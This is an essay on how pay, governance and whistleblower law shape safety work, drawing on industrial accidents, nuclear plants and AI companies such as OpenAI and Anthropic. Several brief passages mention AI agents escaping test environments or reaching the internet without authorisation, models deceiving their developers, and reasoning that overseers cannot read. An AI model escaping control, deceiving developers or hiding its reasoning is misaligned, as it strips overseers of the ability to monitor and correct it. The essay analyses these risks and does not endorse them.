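In *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and dropped objects, which are common and usually hurt one person. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control to prevent a fire, explosion or blowout. Gloves and hard hats can lower the injury rate without making a blowout less likely.

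When the Deepwater Horizon disaster happened, a group of executives was touring the rig, partly to celebrate its low injury rate. BP's safety report for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009 included figures for injuries and lost working days. It also had lines for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, but those lines were blank. The report also left out the number of *kicks*, unwanted flows of oil or gas into a well, which can be the first stage of a blowout.

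CSB gives earlier examples. In 2004 BP's chief executive praised the company's Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" because few workers had reported injuries. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, according to GAO, and an independent panel found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. In 2010 an explosion killed seven workers at a Tesoro refinery in Washington state, a few weeks after the refinery had won a national safety award for its injury record.

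These cases show that a major accident can happen despite a good injury record, which makes the record a poor basis for a bonus meant to reward preventing such accidents. They don't show that a good record makes a major accident more likely, because they were chosen for having had one, and many plants with low injury rates never do.

Measuring how well safeguards work gives better warning signs. CSB suggests that drilling companies track how fast crews respond to kicks, how many near misses they have and what share of safety-critical tasks lack an up-to-date procedure. Transocean and BP had each had near misses whose lessons could have helped at Macondo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

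Companies should still be careful about tying pay to these numbers. A crew that earns a bonus for few kicks has a reason not to report one. Paying for a fast response or a completed inspection is probably safer, because the crew earns the money by doing something an inspector can check.

### When profit improves safety

Profit does not always draw effort away from safety, and the American nuclear industry is a good example. From the late 1990s, electricity utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The utilities had worked under price regulation, which let them pass many costs on to customers. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

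Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with those at reactors that utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the transfers. In an earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated that unplanned power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, serious enforcement actions by 35% and workers' average radiation exposure by 18%.

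The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the data rule out even a moderate increase in their number. The two groups of reactors had similar safety records before the transfers. The transferred reactors then ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunity to have an accident. After Hausman adjusted for this, the falls in unplanned power changes and enforcement actions were larger and statistically significant.

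Her explanation is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. An unsafe event can stop it for months. The new owners had to bear that loss themselves, which gave them a strong reason to maintain the plant well.

The invented engineer's case can include this effect. Suppose each unit of checking also adds k units to the output she is paid for, because faults interrupt production. Then

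c = (1 + kb − 0.5b) / 0.75

If k is greater than 0.5, a higher bonus for output makes her check more. So the effect of paying for output depends on how much output the company loses when people neglect safety.

In a London School of Economics blog summary, Hausman (2014) warns that she could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a dangerous reactor running as long as it produced power.

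AI developers only sometimes face this kind of loss. OpenAI lost weeks of work to its pauses in 2026, so it now has a commercial reason to prevent another escape. But a model with a hidden dangerous ability can keep earning money, just as a reactor with an undetected crack can.

### Shares, promotions and test scores

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which can be worth far more than a salary when the company grows fast. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $2 million, and launching a model now instead of in six months would raise their price by 20%, earning her $400,000. If the early launch also carried a 2% chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless, that risk would cost her only $40,000 on average, a figure that leaves out the harm to everyone else.

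Shares can encourage caution if staff can't sell them for years, because a danger that appears later will still cost them money. But staff can't lose more than the shares are worth, so shares have the same weakness as liability for a company that could go bankrupt. The company can also withhold shares from people who criticise it, as a later section describes.

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he returned within five days. The dismissal had put at risk a planned sale that would let employees sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Many employees were probably also loyal to Altman or angry that the board had barely explained itself, so we can't tell how much the money mattered. But almost everyone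 who could have helped the board enforce its decision had a financial reason to oppose it.

AI companies publish little about how they decide promotions. The best accounts come from former employees of large technology companies, such as the software engineer Michael Lynch, who wrote about why he left Google in 2018. He had spent much of his time fixing bugs and making an old system more reliable, and a promotion committee turned him down because it couldn't see the effect of his work. He then began to avoid any task that wouldn't help him get promoted. This is one person's account, and Google has since changed its review system, but he behaved much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted.

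A safety researcher may have the same difficulty. An engineer who launches a product can point to its users, while a colleague who delays it can rarely prove that the delay prevented anything. Kroll and colleagues argue that incentives often shift effort towards making a system do more, because people see safety work as a source of cost and delay. They add that staff can start to do risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk.

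High scores on standard tests bring AI companies prestige, customers and recruits, so developers have a strong reason to raise their scores. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 ranked high on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the model it released. Critics noticed the difference within days, but it is harder to check whether a company has neglected a danger that no test covers.

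Safety scores can mislead in the same way as injury rates. A developer can measure and reduce how often its chatbot gives offensive answers, but the lower rate is poor evidence of whether an agent can break out of its test environment. An unauthorised internet connection, like the one OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face attack, is a more relevant warning sign, much as a kick (an unplanned flow of fluid into an oil well) can warn of a blowout.

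### The computing power OpenAI promised

A company can protect safety work from these pressures by giving it to a separate team, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests. But that team still needs computers that other teams want for products. Safety and product work then compete for the company's budget instead of one engineer's time.

OpenAI tried to settle this in advance. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it.

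Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

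The promise was weaker than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised 20% would become 2% of the new total. OpenAI also never published a yearly schedule or let an outsider check what the team received. A better promise would set a share of current computing power for each year and have an auditor report whether the team could use it.

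### Attempts to change the rewards

In April 2024 a US government review board blamed an "inadequate" security culture at Microsoft for a breach in which Chinese hackers read senior officials' email. Microsoft then told Congress that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses. It also made security part of every employee's performance review.

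The scheme gives security a place in reviews that might otherwise reward only new products. Its main weakness is that the amount at stake is small relative to total pay. For the year to June 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus because of the breach, and he received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares, so the cut equalled about 7% of what he received.

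Critics also doubt that Microsoft has changed enough. In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for "gross cybersecurity negligence". His complaint was partly about old technology that Microsoft had not yet switched off, so it doesn't prove that the new bonuses failed. The bonus scheme covers computer security, which overlaps with AI safety but doesn't include problems such as a model deceiving its developers.

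OpenAI and Anthropic have instead tried to limit their investors' control. Under OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The foundation's stated purpose is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a safety committee of its board can halt the release of a model. Under an agreement with the state of Delaware, the business's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

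These formal powers are strong, and the rule for directors goes further than most companies would accept. But when the structure took effect, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned against the restructuring, argued that such a foundation would not really control the company. The foundation also received about 26% of the business, so the money for its charitable work depends on the share price. The events of 2023 also showed that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to enforce the decision.

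The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company, so they don't gain financially from its success. The company gave them the right to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. This is meant to create a board that balances profit against the company's public mission. The trustees cannot directly stop a model, but they elect directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive.

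A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because the company had not published the exact rules for overriding it. Trustees who know that shareholders can rewrite their powers may avoid the confrontations the trust exists for.

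Both structures also affect most staff only indirectly. A trustee can help choose a director, and the director can question the chief executive, but an engineer's manager writes the review that decides her promotion. Unless the board also changes what those reviews reward, she has little reason to spend another week looking for faults.

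## What happens to people who report dangers

An engineer who spends another week looking for faults may find one that her managers would rather not hear about. Executives and regulators depend on the people closest to the work to report dangers, because those people usually see them first, but people who report dangers can lose their careers.

### Why people keep quiet

Suppose a fault gives a plant a 1% chance of an accident that would do $500 million of damage, and a report has an even chance of getting the fault fixed. The report is worth $2.5 million in total to the people the accident could harm. But the engineer who noticed the fault would lose only $100,000 in the accident, so the report is worth $500 to her.

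She also has to consider retaliation. In a 2011 survey of American workers described by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered for it. If retaliation would cost her $200,000 in lost pay, a 22% chance of it has an expected cost of $44,000, or 88 times her share of the benefit. (Only the 22% is a real figure.)

Many people report anyway because they think it is right. In the same survey, 65% of workers who saw wrongdoing reported it. Of those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, so fear is only part of the explanation. Some workers feel that reporting would be disloyal, or doubt that managers would act. When several people notice the same fault, each may wait for someone else to report it.

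Punishing one person can silence many others. For example, a company of 200 people might fire an engineer for reporting a fault. If each of the other 199 had a 10% chance of reporting a problem in a given year, and the dismissal halved that chance, the company would lose about ten reports a year. Its managers may take the drop in reports to mean that the company has fewer problems.

The risks also depend on whom the worker tells. An internal report is usually the quickest way to get something fixed, but it may go to the manager who caused the problem. A regulator can order repairs, but it may lack the staff or knowledge to judge the report, as the American offshore regulator did before Deepwater Horizon. A journalist can put public pressure on the company and the regulator, but workers who go to the press generally have the weakest legal protection, and nobody can make a secret private again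 after it is published.

Companies have good reasons to prefer that people report problems internally. Dealing with a problem internally can spare a company fines, a fall in its share price and shareholder lawsuits, according to IZA World of Labor, which summarises research for policymakers.

### Employees who exposed fraud

The best-known figures on whistleblowers come from research on financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles about each case to identify who first revealed it.

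Of 152 frauds that the company's own management and board did not reveal, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%, although both have a formal duty to check companies' accounts. Employees had the advantage of coming across the evidence during their normal work.

Of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

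The 82% figure is based on only about 17 people's own accounts. The sample leaves out anyone whose company listened and quietly fixed the problem, which makes reporting look more dangerous than it is. On the other hand, Dyck and colleagues point out that people who speak up have presumably judged that they can bear the consequences, so an average employee might suffer more. Some whistleblowers may have exposed the fraud because they had already lost their jobs. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal, and it was unclear whether the dismissal or the whistleblowing came first.

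*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a later and larger study from NYU, followed people who had reported fraud against the US government. It found that they suffered substantial financial losses, but these fell mostly on rank-and-file employees. Middle and senior managers didn't appear to lose much. This is bad for safety because the rank and file are often the first to see a physical danger.

### When more reports are a good sign

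A department may have more reports than others because its staff are more willing to report problems, so a manager who assumes it is the worst may be wrong. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She had expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but they had more errors on record. She suspected that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then observed the units and judged how openly staff could talk about errors. The more open units generally had more recorded errors.

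Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson couldn't count errors that nobody detected. But the pattern could arise if safer units report a larger share of their errors. A unit that makes 100 errors and reports 20% of them records 20, while a safer unit that makes 50 and reports 80% records 40.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for companies. Firms faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the system, gave more detail and got a response from management, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. In a 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits.

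The hotline may not fully explain the low number of lawsuits, since a well-managed company could have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits. Still, the study is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company, and against rewarding managers for keeping the number low.

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, so that criticism doesn't depend on anyone's courage. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups that heard from someone who really disagreed produced more original ideas than groups that heard from someone playing the part. Listeners can more easily dismiss an objection if they think the speaker doesn't believe it. The experiment measured ideas in a short discussion, so it doesn't show how many accidents real dissent prevents. But it suggests that the official "curmudgeons" Kroll and colleagues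 want in senior safety jobs should be people with real doubts. Organisations would still need to hear from the workers who see dangers firsthand.

### How aviation persuades pilots to confess

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation exposed this failure to share information, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in response.

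Pilots had a reason not to report their own mistakes to the FAA, the regulator that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to collect the reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a form with a strip that carries her name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify her.

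If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, she can produce the strip as proof that she reported it. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found her guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
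- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

This reverses the usual incentive to stay silent. The pilot benefits personally from reporting, and her anonymity removes most of the risk. AOPA says pilots often file reports to get this protection. The conditions prevent pilots from using it to break rules at will, since a pilot who deliberately flies too low gets no waiver.

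According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the system has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Its analysts warn airlines and regulators about urgent hazards, and researchers can search a database of anonymous reports. To keep the analysts independent, NASA doesn't let them also work for the FAA or an airline.

Researchers can't use the reports to measure how often a mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary and, according to the FAA, less than 20% of reports enter the database. No one can say how many crashes the system has prevented either, since aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976. The system's method also suits an industry with many pilots who make similar mistakes, but if only a dozen people know about a problem, deleting the reporter's name may not hide who she is.

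### Nuclear workers and Millstone

Since 1978, federal law has protected American nuclear workers who report safety problems. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to give her back her job and pay her lost wages. Separately, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine the company.

These protections did not prevent serious trouble at Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, became concerned about how workers were refuelling one of the reactors. They were moving all the hot fuel into a storage pool at once, and sooner after shutdown than the plant's licence allowed. If the pool's cooling had failed, the extra heat would have left less time to respond.

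Galatis spent many months trying to get the company to deal with the problem. When he went to the NRC, he learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. He joined a public petition against the plant in 1995, and *Time* magazine put him on its cover in March 1996. By April, all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down. Galatis said he was harassed at work for raising the issue.

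In October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to bring in independent outsiders to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Two of the three shut-down reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the third never did. The shutdown cost the company far more than the $2.1 million fine that the NRC imposed in 1997.

The order made restarting Millstone depend on how the company treated everyone who raised a concern, which a lawsuit by one employee couldn't have done. One case isn't enough to judge how well this works elsewhere, and the company also had to fix many technical problems that the NRC found at the plant. But the case shows why workers need more than one way to report concerns, since both the company and its regulator had failed to act on what they knew.

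### Rewards for informants

Governments can also pay people to report. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues used this law to test whether rewards make employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards didn't seem to produce many false claims.

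Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees in regulated industries generally blew the whistle more often. Money is therefore a plausible explanation for why healthcare employees did. Successful whistleblowers in their sample received $46.7 million on average, but that average comes from only three settled cases. The later study put the expected reward at about $140,000, which might not make up for a lost career.

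Iwasaki (2025) examines whether such rewards discourage people from reporting internally. An employee who could earn millions from a regulator might not tell her manager, who could have fixed the problem sooner. The Securities and Exchange Commission tries to prevent this in its own reward programme. If an employee reports internally first and goes to the Commission within 120 days, the Commission treats her report as if she had made it on the day she reported internally.

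Rewards are harder to arrange for safety reports, because reporting a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone rarely brings the government any money. Car safety is an exception. In 2021 the American road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was not dealing properly with engine defects. The money came from penalties against Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. Hyundai had dismissed Kim, accusing him of leaking trade secrets.

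### Who has to prove what

Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for reporting a danger. They usually give another reason, such as poor performance or a need to cut jobs, and they hold most of the evidence about what managers thought. The outcome of a retaliation case can therefore depend on what the employee has to prove and what the company has to prove.

Under a *but-for* test, the worker must show that she would have kept her job if she had not reported the danger. Under a *contributing factor* test, she only has to show that the report helped cause her dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway.

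Suppose an engineer misses two deadlines, reports a danger and loses her job. The jury is sure that the report played some part, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that she would have kept her job without it. She loses under the but-for test, which requires that chance to be above 50%. Under the contributing factor test, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but if it means about 75%, she wins, because the jury thinks there is only a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway.

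The Supreme Court applied the but-for test to age discrimination in 2009 and to retaliation for discrimination complaints in 2013. Employers are still trying to extend it to other claims. In a July filing, Radiall (2026), a company that lost a jury trial over family or medical leave, called it the "traditional" test and objected that an appeals court had required a looser one.

Congress chose the contributing factor test for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). One of them is the law for nuclear workers.

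The most important recent case on this test began at the Swiss bank UBS, where Trevor Murray wrote research reports for customers about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The law required his reports to be independent. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) recounts that the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him despite a recent strong performance review. UBS fired him in February 2012. The bank said this was part of thousands of job cuts after a $2.3 billion trading loss, according to Stempel and Luthi in *UBS règle un litige de longue date avec un dénonciateur à New York*.

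A jury awarded Murray $903,300, but the federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because he hadn't had to prove that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that a whistleblower must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt any hostility. This matters because a manager who feels no hostility can still fire an engineer for reporting a problem, just to keep a project on schedule.

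In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit again threw out the verdict for Murray, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The appeals court said that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. The report has affected how the company carries out the dismissal, but it may not be a reason for it.

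That distinction is reasonable, but other appeals courts have used the wording that the New York court rejected, so a whistleblower's chances may now depend partly on where she sues. The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's appeal in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the trial judge ordered a retrial in February 2026 and that the two sides agreed to settle the following month. UBS had fired Murray 14 years earlier, and even a favourable burden of proof does little to reassure a worker who can't wait that long.

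### The employers' case

Employers worry that a worker who expects to lose her job will file a complaint to make herself harder to fire. UBS and the business groups that supported it told the Supreme Court that innocent companies would have to pay for legitimate decisions. The Court answered that an employer can still win by showing that it would have treated the employee the same way if she had reported nothing. A company has a good chance of proving this if it recorded her poor work before she complained, but will find it much harder if it had just praised her work.

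False reports can waste investigators' time and damage innocent people's reputations. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this by protecting only employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. A law that protected only correct reports would discourage early warnings, because a worker who sees one part of a problem can rarely be certain about the rest.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because an engineer may be unable to explain a danger without revealing how the product works. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't let them disclose those secrets to a newspaper. This seems a fair compromise as long as the official who receives the report can understand and act on it.

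The largest gap in legal protection is for people who report dangers that break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Private employees have no such general protection. Federal laws mostly protect them only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws only when they report violations of the law. An engineer who warns about a legal but deadly design may therefore have no legal protection if her employer retaliates.

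## Whistleblowing and retaliation at AI companies

Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers can arise without anyone breaking a law. No American statute limits how capable a model may become or requires a company to keep a model's reasoning readable to humans. A researcher who thinks her employer is about to lose control of a model may therefore have nothing illegal to report, in which case most whistleblower laws won't protect her.

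California's SB 53 has narrowed this gap by making companies' own promises enforceable. A researcher who reports that her company skipped a safety test is now reporting a violation if the company promised that test in its safety framework. Her protection therefore depends partly on what the company chose to promise, since skipping a test it never promised may be just as dangerous but legal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

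Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After the Vox report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. The company then told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

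The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who sees only a 10% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000 from giving one critical interview. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed a contract not to voice any.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

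- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't take away vested pay because of such criticism.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
- Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed.

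Companies have the most reason to resist the last of these, because the letter doesn't specify who decides that the other ways have failed. Managers may have considered a warning carefully and rejected it, while the employee who gave it thinks they ignored her. But if employees have no right to go public, a company can silence a warning by never finishing its investigation. A time limit, which European law has, would help with both problems.

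Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports and published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

### What the law protects

Workers who report dangers from AI can now rely on SB 53 in California or on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers across the US, but it is still a bill in Congress.

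| | California SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | US bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
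| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Federal officials, Congress, or someone at the company with authority over the worker or the problem |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, a court order against the retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; the job back and double the lost pay |

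SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. The law forbids any contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report, so a developer can't use an exit agreement to keep a safety researcher from writing to the Attorney General. But the law doesn't protect warnings to the public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give.

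*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of workers who qualify for its whistleblower protections. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer. An engineer who maintains a developer's computers might be the first to notice an AI agent somewhere it shouldn't be, but SB 53 doesn't cover her if dealing with safety incidents isn't part of her job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected legal violation.

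SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap because it counts only deaths and injuries in a single incident. Suppose an employee finds that a chatbot makes some suicidal users more likely to harm themselves. Even if she expects a hundred deaths, they would happen one at a time, so her report would qualify only if the company had also broken one of the law's other rules.

The EU directive protects more people and gives them more ways to report. In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. A worker may also go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within a fixed period, normally three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

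The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. A worker only has to show that she made a protected report and then lost her job. The employer must prove it had a justified reason to dismiss her. However, each EU country puts the directive into its own law, so a researcher in San Francisco could report through the AI Office's channel and still be unable to sue in a European court.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the American bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Grassley will lose his chairmanship of the Senate Judiciary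 Committee when the Democrats take over, though a bill with sponsors in both parties could still pass.

The bill would fix the main problem with ordinary whistleblower law by protecting people who warn about dangers that are legal. Judges would still have to decide what makes a danger "substantial and specific". Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will escape its developer's control within a year, but can't say how it would do so. A 5% chance of disaster is surely substantial, but a court might not call it specific. Researchers often have to warn about AI in these terms, because they won't know in advance what method a model that is good at deception would use.

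### What companies promise their own staff

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer criticises the policy for offering few specific guarantees and for sending complaints through the company's legal team, which would defend OpenAI if the person who complained later sued. OpenAI can also dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and anyone it dismisses may lose large future payouts.

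In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. It also said that no agreement would stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public, or from revealing that they had signed a promise not to criticise the company. In July 2024, one of its co-founders had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained such promises.

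These commitments come closer than OpenAI's policy to what the Right to Warn letter asked for, but they cover only safety concerns and breaches of one document. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish a full whistleblowing policy. At that time, OpenAI was the only major developer that had published one. Google, Meta and xAI had not, and neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, said whether they would when Transformer asked. SB 53 has since required large developers to have an internal reporting channel and to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require developers to publish their policies.

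Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for better whistleblower protection, wants companies to publish how many people use their reporting channels and how each case ends. OpenAI hadn't agreed to do so at the time of Transformer's article. The outcomes would be more useful than the number of reports, since employees could see whether earlier reports had led to fixes.

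Koch told Transformer that his group asked employees at one AI company, which he didn't name, whether they would support better reporting channels. He said the company's lawyers then sent the group a letter demanding that it stop.

### An executive's dismissal in January 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she raised concerns about child safety and objected to the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

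The timing alone can't show whether OpenAI retaliated, although it looks suspicious. Senior safety staff object to products fairly often, so an executive who loses her job for any reason will probably have objected to something recently. It would help more to know when the discrimination complaint arrived, who investigated it and how OpenAI treated other managers who faced similar complaints. Without that information, outsiders have no good basis for believing either side.

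SB 53 had taken effect that month, but it probably would not have protected her, because harm to children from a chatbot doesn't fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. She could try California's general whistleblower law if she had reasonably believed that the launch would be illegal. Under the federal bill, she could instead argue that OpenAI had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

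Even if her report was protected, she would have to show that it contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for discrimination anyway. OpenAI could well succeed if its investigation was thorough and began before she objected. It would have much more difficulty if the discrimination complaint appeared only after her objections, or if other managers had kept their jobs after similar conduct.

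### Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend) at OpenAI. They wanted AI companies to keep each model's "chain of thought" readable. This is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some newer designs could do more of this reasoning in a form that humans can't read, which might make a model more capable but harder to supervise.

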